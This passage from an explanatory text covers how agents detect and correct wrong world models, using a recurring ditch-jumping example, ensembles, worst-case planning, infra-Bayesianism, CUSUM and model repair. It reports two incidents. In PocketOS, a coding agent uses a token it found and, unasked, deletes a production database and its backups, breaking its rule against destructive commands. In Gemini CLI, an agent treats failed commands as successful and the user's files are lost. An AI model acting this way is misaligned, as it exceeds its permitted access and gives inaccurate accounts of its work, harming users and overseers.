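Systematic error doesn't prove that an agent's world model is wrong either, because the other explanations from the ditch example also apply here. The show-off and the short-sighted planner both know the true odds and still jump every time. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, even agents with exactly correct models scored only 0.049 in one environment, where the best possible score was 0.639, because of weaknesses in their planning and in how they tracked their location. Lu and colleagues make no claims about the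 actions they can't certify, because poor results there might come from bad planning or from a bad model.

Errors can be inconsistent even when they come from a wrong model of what actions do. A language model may in effect make up new assumptions on each attempt, treating wet ground as dangerous in one and harmless in the next. Every failed attempt then contains a wrong belief about an action's effects, but the errors count as variance. A fixed flaw can also produce changing behaviour. The agent in *Epistemic Traps* switches forever between two answers because it can't represent their rewards separately.

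The replacement test separates these cases better than counting does. A tester can run it on a language model by giving the model the true success rate of wet jumps and checking whether it switches to the footbridge. However, a model that keeps jumping may not have updated its belief.

### Does greater capability remove the problem?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues seems to support optimism. A system can't succeed at long and varied goals without an accurate model, so the more it succeeds, the fewer serious errors about effects it can have. Hägele and colleagues found something consistent with this when they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably. If mistaken beliefs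 about effects mostly cause systematic errors, such errors may become rarer as systems grow, though a toy task is slim evidence about language models.

Critics reply that people give more capable systems harder tasks. Suppose a better model raises an agent's success rate per ditch from 95 to 99 per cent. Its chance of crossing 20 ditches without a failure rises from 36 to 82 per cent. But if its owners then send it over 100 ditches, the chance falls to 37 per cent. Hägele and colleagues likewise expect more powerful models to take on longer and more complex work. They found that on hard tasks, larger models' errors were no more consistent than smaller models', and sometimes less consistent.

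Both sides can be right, because they hold different things constant. On a fixed set of tasks, greater capability does reduce wrong beliefs about effects. How many wrong beliefs systems still act on depends on how quickly people expand the set of tasks, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also shows only that success implies accuracy, not the reverse. A system's success at programming doesn't limit its errors about tariffs.

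ARC-AGI-3 is the optimists' best recent evidence, because a system that can work out what its actions do can start with fewer correct beliefs. This ability helps most where a wrong move does little harm, and less where the first mistake is permanent. The theorem excludes permanent mistakes, because it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the effects of actions never change, which is false for the farmer's ditch and for tariffs, where other people respond and may respond more strongly to a more capable agent.

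The theorem's bound can also be too loose for rare effects. Suppose one jump in a thousand, even on dry ground, ends in a serious accident, and the agent loses 10,000 points. This lowers the value of jumping from 8.5 to −1.5, so the agent should take the footbridge. For an effect this rare, the bound at depth 500 and a failure rate of 10 per cent is about 0.002, twice the probability of the accident. The agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence and still believe that the accident never happens.

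## Checking a plan before acting on it

An agent may give a jump from wet ground a 95 per cent chance of success whether it has seen a thousand such jumps or none. A planner that uses only this number will jump in both cases. To check the plan first, the agent needs to know how far it can trust the prediction. One way to find out is to train several models instead of one.

### Disagreement between models

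Researchers call such a group of models an *ensemble*. A planner can use it as follows:

1. Train each model on the same records, but with different random starting values or a different random sample of the records.
2. For each action, calculate the average of the models' predictions and how widely they spread.
3. Subtract a penalty proportional to the spread, and choose the action with the highest remaining value.

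The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the penalized reward as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r is the reward for action a in situation s, u is the models' uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Where there are many records, the models all fit the same facts and tend to agree. Where there are few, each model has to extrapolate, and they often extrapolate differently.

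Suppose the agent's records contain many jumps from dry ground and very few from wet. It trains five models and sets λ to 1. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the five predicted values.

| Ground | Predicted chances of success | Average value of jumping | Spread | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Wet | 0.67, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

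Without the penalty, the agent would jump on both kinds of ground, because both averages are higher than the footbridge's 6. The penalty makes it walk round on wet ground, but it still jumps on dry ground.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) is an influential version for agents that learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out during training. These agents are especially prone to model exploitation, because no new experience corrects the model where it is too optimistic.

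They also proved a guarantee. Assume that u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and that λ converts this error into lost value. Let ε(π) be the total uncertainty that a policy π meets when it runs in the model, with later steps counting less. The model then misjudges the value of π by at most λε(π), so the penalized value is never higher than the true one. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalized value, then for any other policy π,

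true value of π̂ ≥ penalized value of π̂ ≥ penalized value of π ≥ true value of π − 2λε(π).

The factor of 2 appears because the model's estimate of π's return may be too low by λε(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate.

The guarantee fails if u is too small, and Yu and colleagues say that the estimate they used in practice has no theoretical backing. Each of their networks predicted a range of possible results, and the penalty was the widest of these ranges. This penalty doesn't quite measure how much the networks disagree. If they all correctly predict that a jump succeeds exactly half the time, their predictions match, but each range is still wide.

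An algorithm with the penalty had a higher average score than a similar one without it on 11 of 12 sets of records from simulated running and hopping robots, although scores often varied widely between runs. On the other set, from a hopping robot, it scored 24 and the algorithm without the penalty scored 56. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees after learning from records of running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task, so the penalty still allowed the robot to do better than any run in its records.

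*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties on a simulated hopping robot and found that the variance of the ensemble's predictions followed the model's true error most closely. *MOBODY* (2025) trains seven models and subtracts the largest standard deviation among their predictions as a penalty, which its developers found was enough for good performance. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty differently and claims the best results on the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used. But it took most of the scores for other methods from those methods' own papers, and it calls the published results of one method "severely questionable", so small differences in these rankings don't mean much.

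A penalty on uncertainty can also steer an agent towards danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre square among fixed and moving obstacles. The robot collided in 26 per cent of runs without a penalty and in 34 per cent with a strong one. The models' predictions differed most where the robot's next position was hard to predict, and this depended little on how close it was to an obstacle. The penalty therefore pushed the robot towards predictable places, some of them in narrow corridors near moving obstacles.

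Over 200 runs, this is a rise from 52 collisions to 68. Chance could explain part of it, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. When Wang instead penalized plans that passed close to obstacles, collisions fell to 1 per cent, which is unsurprising because closeness to an obstacle is nearly the definition of a collision. A small network that had learned from past collisions cut the rate to 14 per cent, and it is more useful because it doesn't need a hand-picked warning sign. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent can see everything relevant and small changes in course have small consequences.

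### Errors that all the models share

Models that learn from the same records can all be wrong in the same way. In the walkers' log, most people jumped on dry days. Suppose nobody recorded whether the ground was wet. If an agent trains an ensemble on random samples of its 100 jumps, the models' estimates of the success rate are all near 92 per cent, with a spread of less than three percentage points. The penalty is then 0.8, and jumping still seems to be worth 6.9, so the agent jumps. But a jump is really worth 0.25 on a random day and −8 on a wet one. With 1,000 jumps in the log, the penalty would shrink to about 0.3, and the agent would be even more confident in the same mistake.

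*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) defines a plausible model in offline learning as one that agrees with the data wherever there are data. Plausible models can therefore disagree only about what the data don't cover. If the data misrepresent what an action does, the models will all share that error. The simulator for the Wall task learned from positions that recorded only half of each movement, and an ensemble trained on the same positions would probably have made the same mistake.

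The ensemble can reveal a shared error only if it includes a model without that error. One model could be trained on a separate set of days when a coin flip determined whether the walkers jumped. Another could include an unrecorded factor that influenced both the walkers' choices and their results. The log doesn't show how strong that influence was, so the agent ends up with a range of models and no data to choose between them.

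### Choosing for the worst case

One way to decide without choosing between the models is to judge each action by the least favourable of them. If M is the set of plausible models and V(a, m) is the value of action a when model m is true, the agent chooses

a* = argmax_a min_{m ∈ M} V(a, m).

Suppose the agent knows only that its chance of clearing the ditch from wet ground is between 0.40 and 0.95. A jump is then worth between −8 and 8.5, while the footbridge is worth 6 either way. The agent compares the worst values, −8 and 6, and takes the footbridge. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the 0.40 is. Under this rule, the agent jumps only if the lowest plausible chance of success is above 0.87.

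Ni and colleagues treat the uncertainty penalty as a softer version of the same rule. A set of probabilities used in this way is called a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) points out that when there are only two possible outcomes, the set is an interval, such as 0.40 to 0.95.

One reason to represent beliefs as ranges of probabilities is the way people bet. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for red in the second urn explains this preference, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely. A range does explain it, since the worst case for each colour can be below one half.

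The usual objection is that the rule is far too cautious, because it bases the choice on the worst model, however improbable that model is. If the agent thought there was one chance in a million that its success rate was 0.40, and was otherwise sure it was 0.95, jumping would be worth almost 8.5 on average. An agent following the rule would still take the footbridge as long as 0.40 stayed in the set.

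Caution can also stop the agent from learning. Ni and colleagues describe a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The records show that the first machine pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first, so it never learns how often the second pays out. An agent that averages over its models tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. With ten trial rounds, it wins about 4 fewer rounds than the cautious agent if the second machine pays out 10 per cent of the time, and about 40 more if it pays out 90 per cent of the time.

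One reply is that the rule has a principled basis because, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes, it follows from natural axioms about preferences. But a proof of this kind shows only that an agent can follow the rule consistently. It doesn't establish which models the agent should include, and most of the excessive caution comes from including too many.

A better reply is to keep the set no wider than the evidence requires. After 95 successes in 100 jumps from dry ground, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. Jumping is worth 6.7 in the worst case, so even the cautious agent jumps. The set can also change with experience. *Robust Bandits* studies a learner that has to find out from its results which credal set is right.

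An agent can also compare regrets, where the regret of an action is how much worse it does than the best alternative. Suppose the chance of success is between 0.80 and 0.95. The largest regret is 2 points for jumping, when the jump is worth only 4, and 2.5 points for taking the footbridge. An agent that minimizes its largest regret therefore jumps, while the worst-case rule still chooses the footbridge. With the original range, the largest regrets are 14 for jumping and 2.5 for taking the footbridge, so both rules choose the footbridge.

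Ni and colleagues prefer to give each model a probability and maximize the average result. They tested an algorithm that does this, NEUBAY, on 33 sets of records from simulated tasks. Overall, it did about as well as the leading cautious algorithms, and on seven sets its result was the best so far. It did best when the records came from poor performance, or from middling performance that covered a fair range of situations. NEUBAY also measures disagreement between models, but uses it to decide when to stop a simulated run rather than to lower the reward.

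These results don't show which rule is better in general. Averaging works well with slot machines, where a bad round loses little money. If a failure is permanent, a small error in a model's probability may make a disastrous action look acceptable.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Neither averaging nor worst-case planning helps if none of the agent's models is correct. For example, the agent that considers only success rates from 0.90 to 1 jumps from wet ground even when it plans for the worst case.

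An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability to everything the agent might observe, but the real world is usually too complicated for any hypothesis on the agent's list to be exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Kosoy, presents it as a solution to this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open.

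The agent may be unable to predict the farmer who widens his ditch when he finds too many footprints, but it can still adopt the hypothesis "on dry ground, my chance of getting across is never below 0.60". This can be true even if every detailed model the agent has of the farmer is false. If the agent accepts the hypothesis, it plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. In that case a jump is worth −2, so the agent takes the footbridge. It can also consider several such hypotheses and learn which ones fit its experience.

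The theory also changes how the agent updates. Suppose an agent makes the best worst-case plan for a whole day. At noon it discards everything that didn't happen and works out the worst case again. The worst model for the afternoon may differ from the worst model for the whole day, so the agent may abandon a plan that it had good reason to prefer in the morning. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism attaches a number b to each distribution m, which keeps track of value from the possibilities that didn't occur. The agent then judges a plan by the lowest value of

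E_m[utility] + b.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this added term as a difference between the theory and using credal sets directly.

The agent still needs at least one hypothesis whose set contains the truth. The guarantees are also modest, because *Robust Bandits* compares the learner with the best worst-case result under the true hypothesis, which it acknowledges is an easier standard. In the farmer example, that result is 6, which the agent gets by using the footbridge. An agent could meet this standard by using the footbridge every day, even if the farmer never touched the ditch and a jump was worth 8.5.

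### The value of a test

An agent that is unsure about the ditch doesn't have to choose between jumping and walking straight away. It can first try to find out which model is right. Suppose it gives an 80 per cent chance to a success rate of 0.95 from wet ground and a 20 per cent chance to 0.40. Jumping is worth

0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × (−8) = 5.2,

so without more information it should take the footbridge for 6. Now suppose a perfect test would reveal the true rate. The agent would jump if the rate was 0.95 and walk round if it was 0.40, which is worth

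0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.

The test raises the expected value from 6 to 8, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 2 points for it. In general, the value of a perfect test is

E_m[max_a V(a, m)] − max_a E_m[V(a, m)],

which is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the best average result of choosing before.

| Agent's probability that the true rate is 0.40 | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
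|---|---|---|
| 0% | Jump | 0 |
| 1% | Jump | 0.14 |
| 5% | Jump | 0.7 |
| 15% | Jump | 2.1 |
| 20% | Detour | 2.0 |
| 50% | Detour | 1.25 |
| 100% | Detour | 0 |

The agent values the test most when it is nearly indifferent between jumping and walking. In the top row, the agent is certain that the rate is 0.95. It expects the test to confirm this and leave its choice unchanged, so it won't give up any points to run it. If the true rate is 0.40, the test would save it 14 points. Because the agent calculates the test's value from its own beliefs, it sees little value in testing when it is confidently mistaken, even though that is when a test would help most.

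Real tests are rarely perfect. Suppose the agent can practise on flat wet grass, where a jump succeeds as often as a real one. If it initially gives the 0.40 success rate a probability of 20 per cent, one successful practice jump lowers that probability to about 10 per cent, so it jumps. One failure raises it to 75 per cent, so it takes the footbridge. One practice jump is worth about 0.8 points to this agent, and two are worth about 1.4. For an agent that starts at 50 per cent, one practice jump is worth nothing, because even a success would leave the probability at about 30 per cent and the agent would still take the footbridge.

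A planner can also seek out uncertainty instead of penalizing it. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) generates several possible futures for each plan and uses the differences between them to guide exploration. But information isn't always useful. The agent's models might disagree strongly about the depth of the ditch, even if measuring it would settle the disagreement without changing the agent's choice. The formula above assigns value only to information that could change what the agent does.

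### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship model until mid-April, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

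The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, where developers test changes separately from the *production* system that customers use. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a volume, a virtual disk hosted by the cloud company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the production data and the backups stored with it.

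When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It added that it hadn't verified this, checked whether the environments shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation. If this explanation is accurate, the agent held a belief about the state of the world (that this was a staging volume) and a belief about an effect (that deleting it would not affect production).

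One query would probably have exposed the mistake. An August 2026 version of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* includes a query that returns the details of a volume in a specific environment. If the agent had looked up the volume's ID in production before deleting the volume, it should have found that production was using it. An agent that was completely sure the volume belonged only to staging would have seen no reason to check, but one that was 99.9 per cent sure should have run the query if losing the production data was more than 1,000 times as bad as the delay.

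The documentation would have shown that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, since Railway had included that warning by February 2026. But the documentation was easy to misread on whether a deletion could be undone. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery period described in one part of the documentation applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. The agent had used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate.

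The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what it believed when it sent the command, because it wrote the explanation after learning the result and being asked to account for it. A language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake whether it had assumed that production was safe, had never considered production or had noticed the risk and carried on. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be cautious about the details, since some of them came from the chatbot. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab suggests that agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging. This fits the case, but he gives no test of what this agent believed. A replacement test would be better evidence. A tester could recreate the task with dummy data, tell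 the agent that the volume belongs to production and see whether it still deletes the volume.

A wrong belief also can't be the whole explanation, because the agent broke its instructions. It quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. The rule covered commands for git, a tool that tracks changes to code, but the agent acknowledged that deleting a volume was far worse than its examples, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. If it had followed the spirit of the rule, it would have asked first, and the mistaken belief would have done no harm.

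Crane put much of the blame on Railway, the infrastructure provider, for carrying out the deletion without asking for confirmation, storing backups on the same volume as the data and issuing tokens with far too much access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, but conceded that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, many users on X thought that PocketOS might be equally at fault for trusting an agent with critical work.

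PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway recovered the missing data within days. Railway also began applying its existing 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. The delay gives people time to notice a missing database and restore it, but it doesn't make an agent's beliefs more accurate.

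## Detecting and correcting errors from failed predictions

Before an agent jumps, it can check its plan only against what it already knows or suspects. Afterwards it also has a result. If it predicted a 0.95 chance of getting across and is now lying in the ditch, it has some reason to doubt its beliefs, though one fall is weak evidence. It can use the result by working through a loop:

1. Record the situation and what the action should lead to.
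2. Take the action.
3. Observe what happens.
4. Compare the result with the prediction, and decide whether chance could explain the difference.
5. Find the belief that was at fault.
6. Repair that belief.
7. Plan again with the repaired model.

An agent that only replans after a fall goes straight from observing to planning, so it jumps again with the same 0.95.

Recording the prediction before acting helps, because an agent's explanation after a failure is weak evidence of what it expected, as the PocketOS deletion showed. A detailed prediction can also reveal errors that a simple prediction of success would not. An agent that expects to clear an edge by 30 centimetres, but clears it by only 10 on damp grass, can tell that something is wrong before it ever falls. The monkeys that steered a cursor nearly always hit their targets, so their mistaken beliefs showed only in the cursor's crooked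 paths.

The loop detects mistaken beliefs but not bad goals. The show-off who knows that his chance of success is 0.40 also falls six times in ten, but his predictions are accurate, so the comparison shows no error.

### Execution monitoring in an early robot

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes an early version of execution monitoring. A robot at the Stanford Research Institute pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made its plans from hand-written descriptions of actions, which listed each action's preconditions and the facts it made true or false. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot while it carried out the plan.

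Making a new plan after every step would have avoided many problems, but Fikes and colleagues thought it would take too much work. Instead, PLANEX computed which facts had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed, leaving out any that a later step would bring about. For example, if an agent plans to walk to a ditch, jump over it and pick up a ball on the other side, it doesn't need to start on the ball's side, because the jump will take it there.

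| Steps still to do | Facts that must be true now |
|---|---|
| Walk, jump, pick up the ball | The agent is in the field, the ditch is under two metres wide, and the ball is on the far bank |
| Jump, pick up the ball | The agent is on the near bank, the ditch is under two metres wide, and the ball is on the far bank |
| Pick up the ball | The agent and the ball are on the far bank |
| None | The agent has the ball |

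After each action, PLANEX checks such a table from the bottom up until it finds a row whose facts are all true, then carries out the next step in that row. If a friend throws the ball across and the agent catches it, the facts in the bottom row are all true and the agent stops. If the agent falls in and climbs out on the near side, it jumps again. If someone has taken the ball away, no row has all its facts true, so STRIPS has to make a new plan.

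The table omits wet ground because the description of jumping omits it. A monitor that checks only the listed preconditions can't detect a missing one, and repeating the action or replanning doesn't add it.

### How many falls are enough?

When results depend partly on chance, the agent has to calculate how many times as likely a result is under one belief as under another. This is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the agent is unsure whether its jumps succeed 40 or 95 per cent of the time. A fall is 12 times as likely if the rate is 40 per cent, and a success is about 0.42 times as likely. After every jump, the agent multiplies its odds in favour of the 40 per cent rate by the ratio for that result.

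Suppose the agent starts with a 20 per cent probability that the lower rate is correct, or odds of 1 to 4, and practises on flat wet grass. One failure raises that probability to 75 per cent, and two failures, with a combined likelihood ratio of 144, raise it to 97 per cent. One failure and one success leave it at 56 per cent.

Smaller errors take much longer to detect. Mendoza, Simmons and Veloso, in *Detection and correction of subtle context-dependent robot model inaccuracies using parametric regions*, note that a robot may need several observations to tell such an error from noise. Suppose the true rate on wet ground were 0.90 instead of 0.40. A fall would be only twice as likely as at 0.95, and to gather as much evidence as two falls give in the original case, the agent would need roughly 240 jumps instead of about 4. This error wouldn't matter, because jumping at 0.90 is still better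 than the footbridge.

An agent that adds up all its evidence is slow to detect a change in conditions. Suppose each fall adds 3 points in favour of the lower success rate and each success subtracts 1, which is close to the true ratio of their weights. After 1,000 summer jumps with 50 falls, the total is 150 − 950 = −800. When the autumn rain comes, the total rises by an average of only 1.4 points per jump, so the agent would need about 570 wet jumps just to get back to zero.

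The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score drop below zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. After jump t, the score is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where xₜ is 3 for a fall and −1 for a success. The agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level. The table gives the average number of jumps before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

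| Alarm level | What triggers it from zero, at the quickest | Jumps before a false alarm, if the rate is still 0.95 | Jumps before a correct alarm, if the rate has dropped to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One fall | 20 | 1.7 |
| 5 | Two falls in a row | 221 | 3.6 |
| 8 | Three falls in a row | About 2,480 | 5.7 |

A higher level makes false alarms much rarer but lengthens the delay. Each jump from wet ground loses the agent 14 points compared with taking the footbridge, so the delay loses it about 23 points at level 3 and 80 at level 8. A false alarm can lose even more points if the agent responds by giving up jumping, because its mistaken belief about jumping then becomes self-confirming. The agent should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

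### Luck, state or effect

Suppose the agent knows that wet ground is dangerous, judges today's ground to be dry, and falls. It may have been unlucky, or it may have been wrong about the state because the ground was wet under the grass. Its belief about the action's effect may also be out of date, for example because it now carries a heavy rucksack that lowers its chance of success on dry ground to 0.40.

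| Explanation | Probability before the fall | Chance of a fall | Probability after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck, with both beliefs correct | 90% | 0.05 | 43% |
| The ground is wet | 5% | 0.60 | 29% |
| The rate for dry ground is wrong | 5% | 0.60 | 29% |

More falls would make bad luck a less likely explanation, but they couldn't separate the other two, because falls are equally likely under both. Feeling the ground could separate them. If it is dry, the probability of a wrong effect belief rises to 40 per cent, and a second fall from ground that the agent has checked raises it to 89 per cent. The agent can therefore often learn more from a different observation than from jumping again.

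*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) describes a general method for locating faults in a system. The method starts with a description of how each component behaves when it works. If a prediction based on that description contradicts an observation, at least one of the components used to make the prediction must be faulty. Reiter calls these components a *conflict set*. A diagnosis is a set that includes at least one component from every conflict set and would no longer do so if any component were removed.

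For the jumper, we can treat its judgement of the ground, its estimate of the ditch's width and its rule about jumping as components. The first fall contradicts all three together:

{ground, width, rule}.

The agent then measures the next ditch with a tape and falls again, which gives the conflict set {ground, rule}. A wrong estimate of the width can't explain the second fall, so the simplest diagnoses are that the agent misjudges the ground or that its rule is wrong. If it feels the ground, finds it dry and falls a third time, only the rule is left. A diagnosis can also contain several components, so the method can find faults that occur together, which testing one component at a time may miss.

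But the method needs definite predictions. An agent that expects to fall one time in twenty can't treat a single fall as a contradiction. It could combine the two approaches by waiting for a CUSUM alarm and then looking for the components that would explain it.

### Finding out that jumps fail only when it is wet

Knowing that the rule about jumping is wrong doesn't tell the agent *where* it is wrong. Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015), in *Detecting and Correcting Model Anomalies in Subspaces of Robot Planning Domains*, developed a way to search for the situations in which a model's predictions fail. For any group of similar situations, which they call a region, they calculate

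P(results in the region | the region is anomalous) / P(results in the region | the model is right).

Suppose the agent predicts a 0.95 chance of success for every jump and has made 30 jumps, 20 of them from dry ground. For each region, the table compares that prediction with the success rate that best fits the region's results.

| Region | Jumps | Falls | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 30 | 7 | 350 |
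| Morning jumps | 15 | 4 | 47 |
| Jumps from dry ground | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumps from wet ground | 10 | 6 | 94,000 |

Wet ground stands out clearly, but the agent could get an even higher ratio by drawing a separate region around each fall. A region that contains a single fall has a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, and the ratios for seven such regions multiply to 1.3 billion. These regions fit every past fall but would be of little use for predicting the next one.

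Mendoza and colleagues therefore set a threshold that every region must pass, which is higher when anomalies are rarer. If the agent thinks beforehand that one region in a hundred is anomalous, the ratio must exceed 99. The wet ground passes this test easily, but the single falls don't. The program starts with a small region around the latest observation, adjusts its boundaries with the cross-entropy method, and keeps it only if it passes the test. Because the search covers many possible regions, some will look anomalous by chance, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

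The program then corrects the model inside the region only, and in proportion to its confidence c that the region really is anomalous. For wet ground, the new prediction is

0.95 + c × (0.40 − 0.95).

At 90 per cent confidence, this gives 0.46. The agent should take the footbridge once its confidence reaches just over 15 per cent.

Mendoza and colleagues tried the method on robots that pass a ball to each other while opponents try to intercept it. The robots' model predicted whether a pass would succeed from how soon a teammate and an opponent could each reach the ball. It was roughly right about most opponents but couldn't account for a particular team's strengths and weaknesses. In simulation, the corrections cut failed passes by about 10 per cent over the first 50 passes and about 40 per cent within a few hundred. A match allows at most about 540 passes, so the robots could benefit before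 it ended. Less extensive tests on real robots showed a similar trend.

The robots also chose different passes once they had the corrections, so better passing alone doesn't show that the model had improved. In separate runs, Mendoza and colleagues had the robots ignore the corrections, and found that the corrected model still predicted the results better inside the regions it had found. Some of these regions matched flaws in the designers' formulas, such as poor estimates of how long robots took to reach the ball.

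*Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction* (Mendoza, 2017) applied this approach to service robots in an office building. The robots detected that they moved incorrectly in particular areas and that their wheels were starting to fail in turns. An agent can find such a region only in terms of variables it records. In the soccer tests, the program looked at the opponents' positions and speeds and the speed of the ball, so it treated any surprise as caused by the opponents. A jumper that never records whether the ground is wet could at best link its failures to something correlated with wetness, such as the month.

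### Repairing the model

The obvious repair is to add the missing precondition, "the ground is dry", but a single failure rarely shows which precondition is missing. If the agent fell on a wet, windy day with a heavy rucksack, it might forbid jumping whenever any of those three conditions holds, to be safe. Suppose only wetness matters, and each condition occurs independently on half of all days. With the correct precondition, the agent averages 7.25 points per crossing. With all three preconditions, it jumps on one day in eight and averages about 6.3. Since it no longer jumps on dry, windy days, it gets no evidence that wind is harmless.

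Models can also be too strict. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher repair a model that rejects a plan people know to be valid. For example, if a rule forbids jumping ditches wider than one metre and someone jumps a 1.5-metre ditch, the program must change the rule to allow the jump. Plans that work in the model but fail in the world require the opposite correction. A repair program needs both kinds of plan, because otherwise it could accept every successful plan by deleting all preconditions, or reject every failed plan by forbidding all actions.

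The agent could instead relearn the success rate from its results. It should then count wet jumps separately, because adding 4 successes in 10 wet jumps to 950 in 1,000 summer jumps lowers the overall rate only from 0.950 to 0.945. A neural network has no separate entry for wet jumps to replace, so its designers usually retrain it on the situations where it failed. This doesn't always help, as Lee's drone and the maze planner of Agrawal and colleagues showed.

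An agent may also leave its model unchanged and avoid the actions the model mispredicts. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula et al., 2020) does this with a method called CMAX. Whenever an action doesn't have the result the model predicted, CMAX marks it as unreliable in that situation and similar ones. The planner then heavily penalizes plans that use it there. After a fall, the jumper would mark jumping from that spot as unreliable and take the footbridge, without having to learn why it fell.

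CMAX is guaranteed to reach the goal if, at every moment, some path to it avoids all the marked actions. This condition fails if the footbridge is closed and jumping, now marked, is the only way across. The method also takes unreasonably long if the model is wrong about every action. The designer has to choose how far each mark extends. If a mark covers 10 centimetres, the agent may try up to 200 spots along a 20-metre bank, but a mark that covers 30 metres may include the footbridge. If outcomes depend partly on chance, one unlucky fall on dry ground would be enough to mark a good jump.

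A successor, *CMAX++* (2020), learns from experience how useful the mispredicted actions are, so the agent can still choose them. It is guaranteed to reach the goal even if every path includes a marked action, provided that the model never underestimates how well the agent can do from any situation. This optimism leads the agent to try actions it might otherwise avoid, including those on the only route to the goal. The guarantee allows as many steps as the cube of the number of situations, or a million steps for 100 situations, so the agent may be slow to get there.

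### The Gemini CLI case

A language model doesn't normally retrain while it works, so when a command fails, the agent has to keep what it learned in its working text or in a file that it reads later. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that managed this text better, which suggests how much this can matter. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, one programmer said he asked a coding agent to add a note to its instructions after each mistake. He found that this sometimes helped, but that the agent became less predictable as the notes accumulated. This is one person's impression, but many notes about single failures could well cause the same trouble as too many preconditions.

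That discussion was about a failure at an earlier stage of the loop. On 21 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost the files of a user, Anuraag Gupta. He had asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new one. Slashdot describes him as a product lead at a cybersecurity firm who was experimenting with AI coding and wasn't a developer. These accounts are based on his own report, which he posted to Google's issue tracker with what he presented as a full log of the session.

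The agent issued a command to create the new folder and then commands to move the files into it. Afterwards, neither Gupta nor the agent could find the folder. The agent then told him that the first command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later ones as successful. If so, it had recorded the intended effect of its command as an observed fact. PLANEX would have checked whether the folder existed before moving anything, because the rest of the plan depended on it.

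What happened to the files is less clear. Gupta argued that Windows renames a file when the destination folder doesn't exist, so every file took the same name and overwrote the one before. He wrote this with the help of AI and said he knew almost nothing about how the Windows commands worked. Commenters disputed his explanation. One said Windows refuses to move several files to a single name, and another said it creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but none appeared in the log.

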